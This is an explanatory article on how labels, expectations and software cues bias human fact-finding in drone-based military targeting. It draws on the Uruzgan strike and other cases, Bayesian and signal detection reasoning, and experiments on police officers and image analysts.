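# Automation bias and cognitive bias in drone-based targeting: how labels and expectations shape military fact-finding

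## How drone images become targeting decisions

Drone-based targeting is the use of video from unmanned aircraft to find, identify and attack people and objects in war. The people who decide on a strike rarely see the target directly. They rely on video, often filmed at night from several kilometres up, and on descriptions that colleagues, and increasingly software, have already attached to it. Researchers in psychology, law and military studies examine how those descriptions change what viewers think the video shows, because mistaking a civilian for a fighter may get the civilian killed.

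On 21 February 2010 an American Predator drone followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. At 7:38 in the morning its pilot radioed US soldiers some kilometres away that the passengers were 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The soldier on the radio asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The drone crew settled on adolescents, then on early teens, and the soldier replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. Working from the military's transcript, Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the description changed during those two minutes without any change in the scene on the ground. About an hour later helicopters destroyed the vehicles. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the vehicles held more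 than thirty civilians, of whom up to 23 died. Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (1)* lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students going back to university, shopkeepers, and parents taking children to visit relatives.

A label is a category that a person or a program attaches to a person, object or place in an image or a database, such as "military-aged male" or a box marked "vehicle". An expectation is what a viewer believes about a scene before interpreting it. The soldiers in Uruzgan had a strong expectation. Intercepted Taliban radio calls suggested that an attack was gathering, and at 4:54, before the Predator arrived, the soldier directing the aircraft had already told a gunship crew that the vehicles "are bad" and that his side would have to work on getting enough to engage. Holder notes that the vehicles' only link to those calls was their presence in the wider area. Video analysts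 in Florida, watching the same feed as the drone crew in Nevada, reported a child where the crew saw none. One case cannot prove that the expectation made the difference, since analysts and crew also had different jobs, and separating those causes takes experiments.

### From the sensor to the strike

Militaries call the whole sequence, from detecting a target to assessing the result of the attack, the kill chain (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *What is the kill chain*). Uruzgan is an unusually good case for tracing one because, when Holder wrote, no other live drone operation had a comparable public record. The US Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, ran to about 2,000 pages and included a transcript of what the drone crew said on the radio and among themselves.

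The first selection happens at the camera. The sensor operator, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, controlled the zoom and chose between daylight colour and infrared, which shows differences in temperature. That night the operator noticed a cold spot on the passengers' chests. The pilot explained that Afghan men wrap things in their clothing so that nobody can identify them, and the cold spot was interpreted as a hidden weapon.

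Image analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, known as screeners, also watched the feed. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that a civilian contractor oversaw them. In a chat window, the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles at 5:36 and two children at 5:38. Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which follows the night minute by minute through the Army's documents, gives these times. The analysts also mistakenly agreed with the crew about rifles that did not exist, and they later counted no women among the passengers, although there were women on board. A typed message also leaves out the video frames it is based on and any doubt the analyst felt.

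In Nevada, a mission intelligence coordinator read the analysts' messages aloud and the pilot decided what to radio to the soldiers. The pilot complained that the analyst had not written "possible child", and then reported "two possible children" to the soldiers. He later told investigators that the crew did this whenever it was unsure of an analyst's call. At 5:40 the analysts described a man helping a child into a vehicle. A minute later the pilot reported a potential use of human shields, though Gregory cannot tell whether the crew was reinterpreting that message or something else on the screen. Around 7:00 the vehicles turned west, and the lead analyst wrote that they were too far from the soldiers to be flanking them (circling round to attack from the side). The coordinator dismissed this, and nobody in the crew passed it on, so the soldiers could not know that the analysts and the crew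 disagreed about what the video showed.

The crew had begun calling the passengers "MAMs", for military-aged males. The term does not appear in the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when US troops may fire. Holder argues that in practice it worked as a presumption that a man of fighting age was a combatant until proved otherwise. The soldier directing the aircraft told investigators that the category could include a boy of 13. A separate Air Force inquiry, quoted by Type Investigations (2013), concluded that the crew's faulty communications allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males".

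The ground force commander, an Army captain, had to make the decision while running a village search. He relied on intercepted Taliban calls and on the drone crew's reports, which came through his joint terminal attack controller, the soldier who directs aircraft and who had asked about toddlers. The analysts' words therefore reached him only after passing through both the crew and the controller. The wording became more definite even faster at his headquarters in Kandahar, where the log entry for 5:36 recorded a positive identification of 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons, two minutes after the pilot had reported one possible rifle.

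Positive identification is the finding, to a required level of certainty, that a person or object is a lawful target. The American rules in Afghanistan required "reasonable certainty". The crew mostly used "positive identification" to talk about rifles, but having a rifle does not establish that someone is a lawful target in a province where civilians may also own guns.

The drone crew had no military lawyer to consult. In Kandahar, an officer on the day shift fetched one, who read printouts of the chat on the way and arrived shortly after 8:00. A lawyer in that position can compare a description with the rules, but checking whether the description is accurate is much harder with less than an hour left. The printouts also contained only typed messages, so they left out the cockpit conversation in which the crew had argued for raising their estimates of the children's ages.

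The helicopter crews who fired had no access to the drone video. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal code, "AirTIC", which meant that troops might soon be in contact with the enemy. The prefix was dropped as the request was passed on, so the pilots scrambled for "troops in contact", a firefight already under way. They expected 35 to 50 Taliban closing in on soldiers they knew. They struck at about 8:46, and within six minutes someone watching reported women in the wreckage.

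The people involved in a drone operation usually work in different places. In a strike in Helmand that killed American troops by mistake, the marines, the drone crew, the analyst and the coordinator were in four separate places, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

### What the video leaves out

Some information is missing because the sensor could not record it. *Above the law* (Krebs 2023), a study of four American and Israeli operations, sorts such gaps by their source. Infrared works in the dark but does not record colour, which armies use to mark medical buildings. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 patients and staff. The crew's reliance on infrared, which could not show the red of the hospital's cross, partly explains the attack,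 according to *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, Krebs's essay for the Lieber Institute.

Aerial video often has no sound, so viewers cannot hear whether people are shouting orders or calling to their children. Faces are usually too small or blurred to help, so viewers judge by height, gait and clothing. The Uruzgan sensor operator doubted the report of a child because nobody on the screen had looked short enough. After a 2014 strike on a Gaza beach killed four boys, Israeli officials said the aerial view could not have shown that they were children.

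Drone images also leave out whatever is outside the frame or happens when the drone isn't watching. In January 2009, an Israeli commander in Gaza saw a grainy drone image of five men carrying firewood and mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. Around a hundred members of the Al-Samouni family were behind the door next to the men, in a house that Israeli soldiers had ordered them into the day before. Israeli fire killed 21 members of the family. The image showed neither the people indoors nor the previous day's order, though Krebs notes that communications with the ground battalion were available and could have supplied this context.

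Watching for longer does not necessarily fill these gaps. The crew in Uruzgan followed the vehicles for more than three hours, and in Kabul in August 2021 American drones followed a white Toyota for eight hours before a strike killed ten civilians. More hours of the same view give viewers more to interpret, but they still cannot hear sound, see faces or look inside a house. Krebs argues that viewers seldom allow for these gaps because the picture is vivid and the gaps are invisible. She does not conclude that commanders would do better without video.

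### Boxes on the screen and lists of targets

Software now adds labels before an analyst writes anything. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, use "vision AI" for programs that detect, track and label items on a screen. Developers start with a large set of images in which people have marked the right answer, such as which figures carry a weapon. A neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable numbers called weights, predicts the answer for each example, and the training procedure changes the weights to reduce the errors. The trained network takes the pixel values of a new video frame and returns, for each object it detects, the position of a rectangle around it, a category such as "building", "vehicle" or "person", and usually a score.

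The display draws the box if the score passes a threshold someone has set. A low threshold produces more false boxes, and a high one leaves more real objects unmarked. Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so a label follows an object as it moves. The person at the screen normally sees the highest-scoring category but not the second-highest.

The network can only choose among the categories its developers gave it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that performance can drop quickly when the real scene differs from the training images, that tiny changes to pixel values can change a prediction, and that it is hard to trace why a network with millions of weights gave a particular answer. The people who labeled the training images are in effect part of the kill chain, although they did their work months or years earlier and never saw the scene.

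A strike can be disastrous even when software has correctly identified the object it hits. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home and that two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. On Shabibi's account, the software was right that the object was a vehicle, but the belief that it was hostile came from elsewhere, and a vehicle detector could not have tested that belief.

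At a later stage, software called a decision-support system analyses data and proposes identifications, targets or actions for a human to accept or reject. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with text and shows potential targets on a map. Detected objects are only one of its inputs. A reviewer can check a box on a video by looking at the pixels under it, but checking a proposed target may mean reopening several sources, each with its own labels. Reviewers are less likely to do this when they work fast. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This saves labour but leaves fewer people who might notice an error.

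### Naming the errors

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from the judgement that the available evidence warrants. A strike on the wrong people does not by itself prove bias, because even a careful viewer will sometimes be wrong when the images are poor.

Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes. When the Uruzgan crew could not find rifles, they concluded that the men were hiding them. Since the crew would have treated either finding a rifle or not finding one as evidence against the passengers, the search could not have cleared anyone.

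Anchoring is adjusting too little from a first estimate or classification. In Kabul, US forces had intelligence that attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, and the one they found belonged to a man with no link to any attack. Krebs suggests that the first classification of his car then anchored how analysts interpreted everything they saw that day. The official investigation instead cited confirmation bias. Both descriptions fit, and it is hard to tell from a single case which is right.

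Automation bias is relying on an automated cue more than its accuracy warrants. An automated cue is any mark, alert, classification or recommendation that software produces. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong cue. An example would be an analyst accepting a program's marking of a farmer's shovel as a rifle, although the video looks more like a shovel. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whom Krebs cites, gives a targeting example in which staff treat the absence of a warning about a protected site as approval to attack it.

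Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who has watched a program mistake carts for trucks all week might ignore its correct alert that there are people in a courtyard. Nobody can tell whether an analyst trusts a program too much or too little without knowing how accurate the program is.

Holder's explanation of the Uruzgan radio conversations relies less on psychology. In this account, the soldiers and the crew wanted a strike that the rules would permit, which gave them a reason to interpret each ambiguous image in a way that kept the strike permissible. Incentives and bias can lead people to say the same thing on the radio, but they call for different remedies, because teaching a crew about confirmation bias does not change what its members are trying to achieve.

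All of these are errors of fact-finding, which means working out what is or was true, either before a strike or in a later investigation. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, depends on fact-finding. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and may not aim attacks at civilians. They must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and Krebs thinks this duty may include correcting for biased readings of drone video.

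## How labels and expectations change a judgement in theory

A label can reasonably influence how an analyst interprets a drone video. If a reliable informant reports that a car leaving a certain compound carries explosives, it is sensible to take an odd movement beside that car more seriously than usual. It would be a mistake to see explosives in a blurred shape only because the informant mentioned them, though the two judgements may look alike to an observer.

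Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" covers both analysts. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts two views. On the functional view, a bias is an assumption that goes beyond the evidence and narrows the possible interpretations, and nobody could interpret an ambiguous scene without making some. On the norm-theoretic view, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. Defining cognitive bias as a departure from what the evidence warrants follows the norm-theoretic view, and applying that definition requires a way to work out what the evidence warrants.

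### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence when the relevant numbers are known. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 vehicles under observation, or 2%, carry a bomb. A suspicious sign, such as the driver loading a heavy container, appears for 90% of the vehicles with bombs and 10% of the others, which makes 180 with bombs and 980 without. A vehicle that shows the sign therefore has a 180 in 1,160 chance of carrying a bomb, or about 16%. Someone who remembers the 90% but forgets how rare bombs are will greatly overestimate the chance that the vehicle carries one.

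If a second sign has the same rates and is independent of the first within each group, bomb vehicles with the first sign are no more likely than other bomb vehicles to show the second, and the same is true of harmless vehicles. Both signs then appear on 162 of the bomb vehicles and 98 of the harmless ones, so the probability that a vehicle showing both is a bomb vehicle rises to about 62%.

Suppose instead that the second sign is ambiguous, perhaps the driver glancing around, and the analyst finds it suspicious only because of the container. The analyst would then have reported it for all 1,160 vehicles that showed the first sign, so it doesn't help distinguish bomb vehicles from harmless ones, and the probability stays at 16%. A commander who hears of "two suspicious signs" and takes them to be independent will put the probability at 62%. In an intermediate case, where the first sign led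 the analyst to report a second for 95% of the bomb vehicles and 60% of the harmless ones, the probability would be about 23%.

The analyst can reasonably use the container when forming an overall opinion of the vehicle, but it is a mistake for anyone to then count that opinion as evidence separate from the container. This is easy to do in a kill chain, because people pass on conclusions without the reasons for them. To the extent that the drone crew in Uruzgan described armed men because it already expected Taliban, the ground force commander, who also knew of the intercepted calls, was hearing the same suspicion twice.

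The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the invented example, 20 bomb vehicles and 8,820 harmless ones lack the first sign, so a vehicle without it has about a 0.2% chance of carrying a bomb. If finding a sign raises the probability, looking properly and not finding it must lower the probability, whatever the exact numbers. The Uruzgan crew broke this rule when it took the absence of visible rifles to mean that rifles were hidden.

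Analysts can't do this calculation on the job because nobody knows the true rates for vehicles in a war zone. A practical test based on the same reasoning is whether the viewer would have reported the same thing without the label. Experimenters can check this by showing the same footage with different labels.

### Seeing better or accusing more readily

A label can change what viewers report by making them better at telling fighters from civilians, or by reducing the evidence they need to call someone a fighter. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each person on the screen gives the viewer some impression of hostility. Fighters give a stronger impression on average, but some civilians seem more hostile than some fighters. The viewer answers "hostile" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

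The hit rate, H, is the share of fighters whom the viewer calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of civilians whom the viewer calls hostile. Two quantities follow from them:

- sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a rate into a position on the bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average impressions that the two groups make, so it is zero for a viewer who is guessing. The criterion is the position of the viewer's threshold. A criterion of zero means that the viewer favours neither answer, and a negative value means that the viewer leans towards saying "hostile".

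In another invented case, a viewer judges many people without a label and then judges similar people after someone has labelled them hostile.

| | No label | "Hostile" label |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.45 |

The label makes the viewer more likely to judge anyone a fighter, but it hardly changes sensitivity, the viewer's ability to tell fighters from civilians. Among 100 fighters and 900 civilians, the viewer with the label correctly identifies ten more fighters and mistakes 135 more civilians for fighters.

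This may not show up in a simple accuracy score. If half the people on the screen were fighters, the viewer's accuracy would fall only from 80% without the label to 77.5% with it, even though false accusations would rise by three quarters. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this reasoning to advice from AI. A recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and therefore which errors the analyst makes, without changing overall performance.

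Lowering the threshold is sometimes the right response to a label. If only errors do harm, the best threshold is the odds that the person is a civilian, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. A label that is real evidence that the person is a fighter should therefore lower the threshold, by an amount that depends on the label's accuracy. In the standard version of the model, where impressions of both groups vary equally, the viewer in the table now accepts a little less than half the strength of evidence required before. If the old threshold was right and the relative harm of the two errors has not changed, the new threshold is right only if a fighter is about 2.1 times as likely as a civilian to be given the label. "Military-aged male" does not meet this condition once the viewer knows that the person is a grown man, because it fits every other grown man in the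 province equally well.

These measurements need many cases in which the truth is known, so nobody can calculate a criterion for a single strike. In a small experiment, a viewer may catch every target, and z is infinite for a hit rate of 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, describes the usual correction, which is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of targets. The criterion also cannot show whether the label makes a shovel actually look more like a rifle or only makes the viewer more willing to say "rifle", because it falls in the same way in both cases.

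### When expectations help

People who know what to expect usually perceive more accurately, which is a serious objection to treating expectations as a hazard. An analyst who knows that it is harvest time will correctly interpret most long objects on men's shoulders as tools, including ones too blurred to identify. Expectations can even raise sensitivity. An analyst who knows that bomb-layers in a district run a wire along the ditch can zoom in on the ditch to check for one.

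Relying on an expectation is reasonable when it matches how common the expected thing is at that place and hour, and when the viewer lets a clear picture overrule it. Expectations learned in one district may be wrong in the next. Analysts who seldom find out who was in a vehicle they watched have little evidence for correcting their expectations.

Even an accurate expectation causes problems when someone wants to use the video to check it. Suppose intelligence puts the chance that a man is a fighter at 60%, and the drone then shows a blurry posture that is only 1.2 times as common among fighters as among civilians. The correct probability is now 64%. A viewer who reports "probably a fighter" has reasoned correctly, but nearly all of that judgement came from the intelligence, so a commander who asked for the video to test the intelligence is mostly getting the same intelligence again. The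 effect is stronger when the picture is poorer, which is a problem because poor pictures are the ones that people most need to check.

### Krebs's three kinds of problem

Errors can enter before or after anyone forms an expectation, and Krebs sorts them by source. Technical problems concern what the equipment can record and how well it works, regardless of who is watching. Cognitive problems are biases, such as confirmation bias and anchoring, that would affect the same people even if they were reading a paper report. Krebs adds two more biases that matter for drone video. Representativeness bias means judging people by how closely they resemble a familiar type, such as the insurgents in a training scenario. Availability bias means overestimating the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as another attack like last week's.

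Human-technical problems arise, or get worse, when people and machines work together. Krebs includes automation bias in this group, along with salience, the tendency of a moving picture to draw attention away from a typed message. Operators may also lose the ability to judge without the equipment. Krebs argues that the view from above makes people look interchangeable and therefore easier to treat as targets.

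In an invented example, an infrared camera shows a man crouching beside a road at night but cannot show that his vest is orange. The analyst has read a warning about bomb-layers and concludes that the man is burying something. Everyone is watching him, so nobody reads a message that a repair crew is due at that spot. Krebs describes the same sequence in general terms: technical limits leave gaps, people fill the gaps with interpretations, and the way they use the equipment affects those interpretations further. A colour camera would help with the vest but not with the unread message. In signal detection terms, losing the colour lowers sensitivity, while the warning mainly moves the criterion.

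The categories overlap, as Krebs acknowledges, and salience could fit under either of the last two. The model sorts causes but does not predict how often each occurs. Krebs applied it to four operations that went wrong, so those cases cannot show how often people handle the same difficulties well.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Researchers explain automation bias in three main ways, and the explanations make different predictions about what would reduce it.

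One explanation, from the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is that people save effort by relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information and checking it. An analyst who sees a box marked "rifle", for example, would not replay the footage. If this is right, errors should become more common as checking takes more work, and should largely disappear when the contradicting evidence is in plain view.

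Labels and expectations can also change a judgement by reducing attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. If so, busy operators should make more errors. An operator could also look directly at contradicting evidence on the screen and fail to take it in, so displaying that evidence might not be enough.

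The third is misplaced trust, in which people believe the machine is more accurate than it is. They might notice evidence that contradicts the machine and follow it anyway. Making the evidence easier to see would not help them much, but learning how often the machine fails might.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a cue without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person pays attention to that evidence and still follows the cue. They exclude cases where the operator had no realistic chance to check, for example because of an impossible workload. In those cases, the fault lies with whoever arranged the work.

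In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tried to distinguish failing to check other evidence from "discounting" it, which means seeing it but giving it too little weight. Students read scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and were told how reliable each was. Overall they showed no preference for the computer, and when both sources recommended some action, most followed the more reliable one. Skitka concludes that people who wrongly follow an aid have usually failed to check the other evidence. The result fits that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence against misplaced trust than it appears, because students who are told exactly how reliable a computer is have no chance to overestimate its reliability.

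A flight simulation in the same report raises another problem for the explanation based on trust. Students with an automated aid missed events that unaided students noticed, even though on average they underestimated the aid's reliability. They had stopped watching closely without believing that the aid was nearly perfect. The explanations are still compatible, since trusting a system is one reason to stop watching it.

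Some apparent automation bias may be a preference for action. Alerts usually recommend action, while a normal gauge reading implies that nothing is needed. When Skitka varied which source recommended acting, people tended to follow that source, especially when acting carried little risk or doing nothing seemed dangerous. Soldiers who think an attack is coming may also prefer to act, whether or not they are using software.

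In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace automation bias to the organisation around a system as well as to its users and design. They contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operating practices favoured trusting the machine, with the Navy's AEGIS system, whose practices favoured human judgement.

### Reliable systems and rare errors

A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but a human reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight of AI as a separate signal detection task, in which the signal is an error by the software. A hit means catching an error, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct identification.

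A hypothetical reviewer catches 80% of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct identifications. If the software makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 identifications, the reviewer rejects 800 wrong ones and 450 right ones, so most objections are justified. If the software makes only ten errors, the reviewer catches eight and wrongly rejects about 500 correct identifications, so fewer than 2% of objections are justified. The reviewer, or an impatient superior, learns that objections are nearly always mistaken, and the reviewer starts to demand stronger evidence before objecting.

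People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in people labelling images. In one version of the experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Reliable software also gives reviewers little practice at recognising its errors. If developers have already fixed the obvious errors, those that remain may be the most convincing.

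The better software can still be safer overall. If the reviewer catches only three of its ten errors, seven get through, compared with 200 from the worse software. But the reviewer adds less protection, and an organisation that counts on its reviewers to catch 80% of errors will be mistaken. The best threshold for objecting also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, so reviewers should not approve everything just because errors are rare. If a missed error may kill a family while a needless second look takes a minute, they should object far more often than the frequency of errors alone would suggest.

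### Telling reasonable reliance from bias

An analyst who follows a wrong recommendation may be acting reasonably. If the software is usually more accurate than the analyst, and nothing on the screen suggests that this case is different, following the recommendation is more likely to be right than overriding it. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this objection to their idea of strong automation bias and reply that a person's lack of confidence does not make deference rational. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring program was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but accepts its result for just such a person. The example supports their reply because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the program in that case.

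Outcomes alone are a poorer guide to automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathologists replaced their own estimates with an AI's 67 times. They count the 38 changes that made the estimates worse as automation bias, but the other 29 made them better. If the pathologists could not tell good advice from bad beforehand, they could not have accepted only the good advice.

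*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that over-reliance is commonly defined as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition mixes up two failures. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. A person over-relies on the AI if this probability is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

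Suppose an analyst and a program disagree about 100 images, each of which shows either an armed or an unarmed person. The program is right about 70 of them, and nothing indicates which. A rational analyst would always accept the program's answer and be right 70 times. An analyst who accepts it 70 times, choosing at random, will be right about 58 times. That analyst will have accepted about 21 wrong answers, which is over-reliance by the common definition, but would have been right more often by relying on the program more.

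Now suppose that all 30 of the program's errors occur in images with visible smoke. A rational analyst would accept the program's answer for the clear images, reject it for the smoky ones, and be right every time. The analyst who accepts 70 answers at random follows the program just as often but is wrong 42 times. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell when the AI is the better guide. To avoid it, the analyst needs to learn to notice smoke, whereas an analyst with no clues needs to know the program's track record.

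The calculation assumes that the person forms a judgement before seeing the AI's. This assumption fails when software draws boxes on live video, because the analyst sees the label and the picture at the same time, and there is no record of what the analyst would have seen without the label.

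## Experiments on expectations, labels and live video

A researcher could test whether labels change what people see in drone video by showing many viewers the same clips, telling some that the figures are "military-aged males" and others that they are farm workers, and comparing both groups' answers with the truth. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Krebs wrote in 2023 that researchers had largely neglected the use of aerial images in military decisions. She is running a series of experiments, funded by the Australian Research Council, in which people in Germany, Australia and the United States respond to hypothetical military scenarios. The experiments test, among other things, whether drone images influence people more than information in other forms, and whether it matters if a conclusion came from a person or an algorithm. None of the comparisons listed in the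 announcement of her 2025 Leiden University lecture on the experiments involves showing the same footage under different labels, and no results seem to be public yet.

The available evidence comes from people judging things other than military targets, such as a man reaching into his jacket or a stain on the ground near a pipeline.

### Police officers who expect a gun

In Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), 306 serving American police officers, each armed with a laser pistol, faced a simulator screen one at a time. They came from 18 agencies and had an average of 11 years' experience, according to Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. Every officer heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser, a man walking around a house and looking in the windows. Taylor randomly assigned what they heard next: about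 a third heard nothing more, a third heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and a third heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. The screen then showed a man with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out either a phone, which he pointed at the officer as if filming, or a handgun.

*Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) reports that, among officers who saw the video with the phone, 28% of those who received no update shot the man. This rose to 62% among officers who had been told about a gun and fell to 6% among those who had been told about a phone. Each combination of message and video had only about 50 officers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the 34-point gap between the gun message and no update is too large to attribute to chance.

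Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias. That may be right, but the experiment cannot establish it. The messages were unrelated to what the man was about to draw, but the officers had no way of knowing this, and outside a simulator a report of a gun is usually a good reason to expect one. The experiment measures how much harm a wrong label can do, but not whether the officers trusted the label more than they should have.

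Every officer who saw the handgun fired, whatever the dispatcher had said. Because the hit rate was 100% in all three groups, signal detection theory can't be used to tell whether the officers' threshold for shooting changed or their ability to tell a phone from a gun did. Taylor informally observed that officers who expected a phone fired much later at the man with the gun. This suggests that they wanted more evidence before shooting, which helped them avoid shooting the man with the phone but could have got them killed by the man with the gun.

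In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac found a much smaller effect. They showed 102 students and 51 police officers photographs of men holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a soda can, and gave them 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". A line of text before each photograph gave the man's race and sex and, in half the trials, said that he was armed. The participants knew that this warning was usually but not always correct. Of the men with a warning, 75% were armed, compared with 25% of the others.

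The first two rows below come from the average error rates that Johnson and colleagues report, and the other two follow from the signal detection formulas.

| | No warning | "Armed" warning |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men shot, H | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| Unarmed men shot, F | 14.7% | 20.2% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Criterion, c | 0.14 | −0.08 |

The warning made participants readier to shoot but did not change their ability to tell guns from other objects. It led them to shoot more unarmed men in the simulation, yet they relied on it less than they should have to minimize errors. The criterion that minimizes errors is the natural logarithm of the odds that the man is unarmed, divided by d'. That gives about −0.6 with the warning and +0.6 without it, a gap of 1.2, whereas the participants' gap was 0.22. Someone who thinks that shooting an unarmed man is the worse error should raise both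 criteria but keep the gap between them the same. The calculation is rough because it pools 153 people working under extreme time pressure. Still, it means that a rise in false accusations after a label does not by itself show that people trust labels too much.

### Leaning towards an answer or reading the picture differently

The criterion cannot show whether a warning makes a wallet look more like a gun, so Johnson and colleagues used response times as well as answers. Their drift diffusion model treats a decision as a path that starts between two boundaries, "shoot" and "don't shoot". The path wanders as the viewer takes in noisy evidence, and the decision is made when it reaches a boundary. A warning could move the starting point, so that the viewer leans towards shooting before the picture appears, or it could change the drift rate, the average strength and direction of the evidence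 the viewer gets from the picture.

The warning had a large effect on the drift rate. When it was wrong, seeing a harmless object pushed participants towards "don't shoot" more weakly than usual. When it was correct, seeing a gun pushed them more strongly towards "shoot". The researchers suggest that people who have been warned stop exploring the picture and look for confirmation instead. The warning also had a large effect on the starting point, but shifted it towards not shooting, which the researchers had not expected.

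A second experiment makes the drift rate harder to interpret. Another 102 students judged the same photographs without warnings, but they gained or lost points for their decisions. In one block, shooting an armed man earned 25 points and shooting an unarmed man lost only 5, so shooting was the better choice when in doubt. The other block rewarded holding fire. Students shot 38.7% of the unarmed men in the first block and 20.6% in the second. The points moved the starting point, as the model predicts. They also changed the drift rates, even though points contain no information about what a man is holding. A changed drift rate is therefore weak evidence that anyone literally sees a different object.

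The reward points changed the rate of wrong shootings by about 18 percentage points, while the warning in the first experiment changed it by between 5 and 6. This comparison is weak evidence because the size of the rewards was arbitrary and the two experiments had different participants, but it is consistent with Holder's emphasis on incentives in Uruzgan.

An accurate description can also remove a bias. With no advance information, the students tended to shoot Black men more than White men. When a line of text had already given the man's race, that difference disappeared.

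Taylor's effect may be larger because the officers made a single decision about a fast, threatening gesture, after hearing from a source they normally rely on. Johnson's participants each made at least 160 decisions, learned after each one whether they had been right, and knew that the warnings could be wrong. A drone analyst also makes repeated judgements, but seldom learns how reliable a label is or whether the last judgement was right.

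### Image analysts who receive a hypothesis

Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, came closest to testing the people who interpret aerial images. They recruited ten spectral analysts at MITRE, an American research organisation. Spectral analysts identify materials by the wavelengths of light those materials absorb. Each analyst worked on six problems. A typical problem included images and spectral measurements of a pipeline site with a history of leaks, and the hypothesis that a patch of stained ground was a new oil spill. The data supported the hypothesis in three problems and contradicted it in the other three.

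Five of the analysts worked without any special aid, which gave 15 answers for each type of problem. They interpreted the data correctly in 12 of the 15 cases where the hypothesis was right, but in only 6 of the 15 where it was wrong. In six of the other nine, they took data that contradicted the hypothesis as support for it, and in three they thought the data favoured neither side. Nobody had told the analysts that the hypotheses were true or given them a reason to prefer them.

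One of the researchers' colleagues objected that the analysts may have been prudent, since overlooking a chemical leak could kill people, while a false alarm only wastes an inspection. Lehner and colleagues reply that this does not fit every problem; in one, the analysts only had to determine whether two minerals were present. The researchers also never paired the same data with both a right and a wrong hypothesis, so the problems with wrong hypotheses may simply have been harder. The other five analysts, who had to write down alternative causes for what they saw, interpreted 13 of those 15 cases correctly, so the problems were solvable. However, the comparison still depends on five people in each group.

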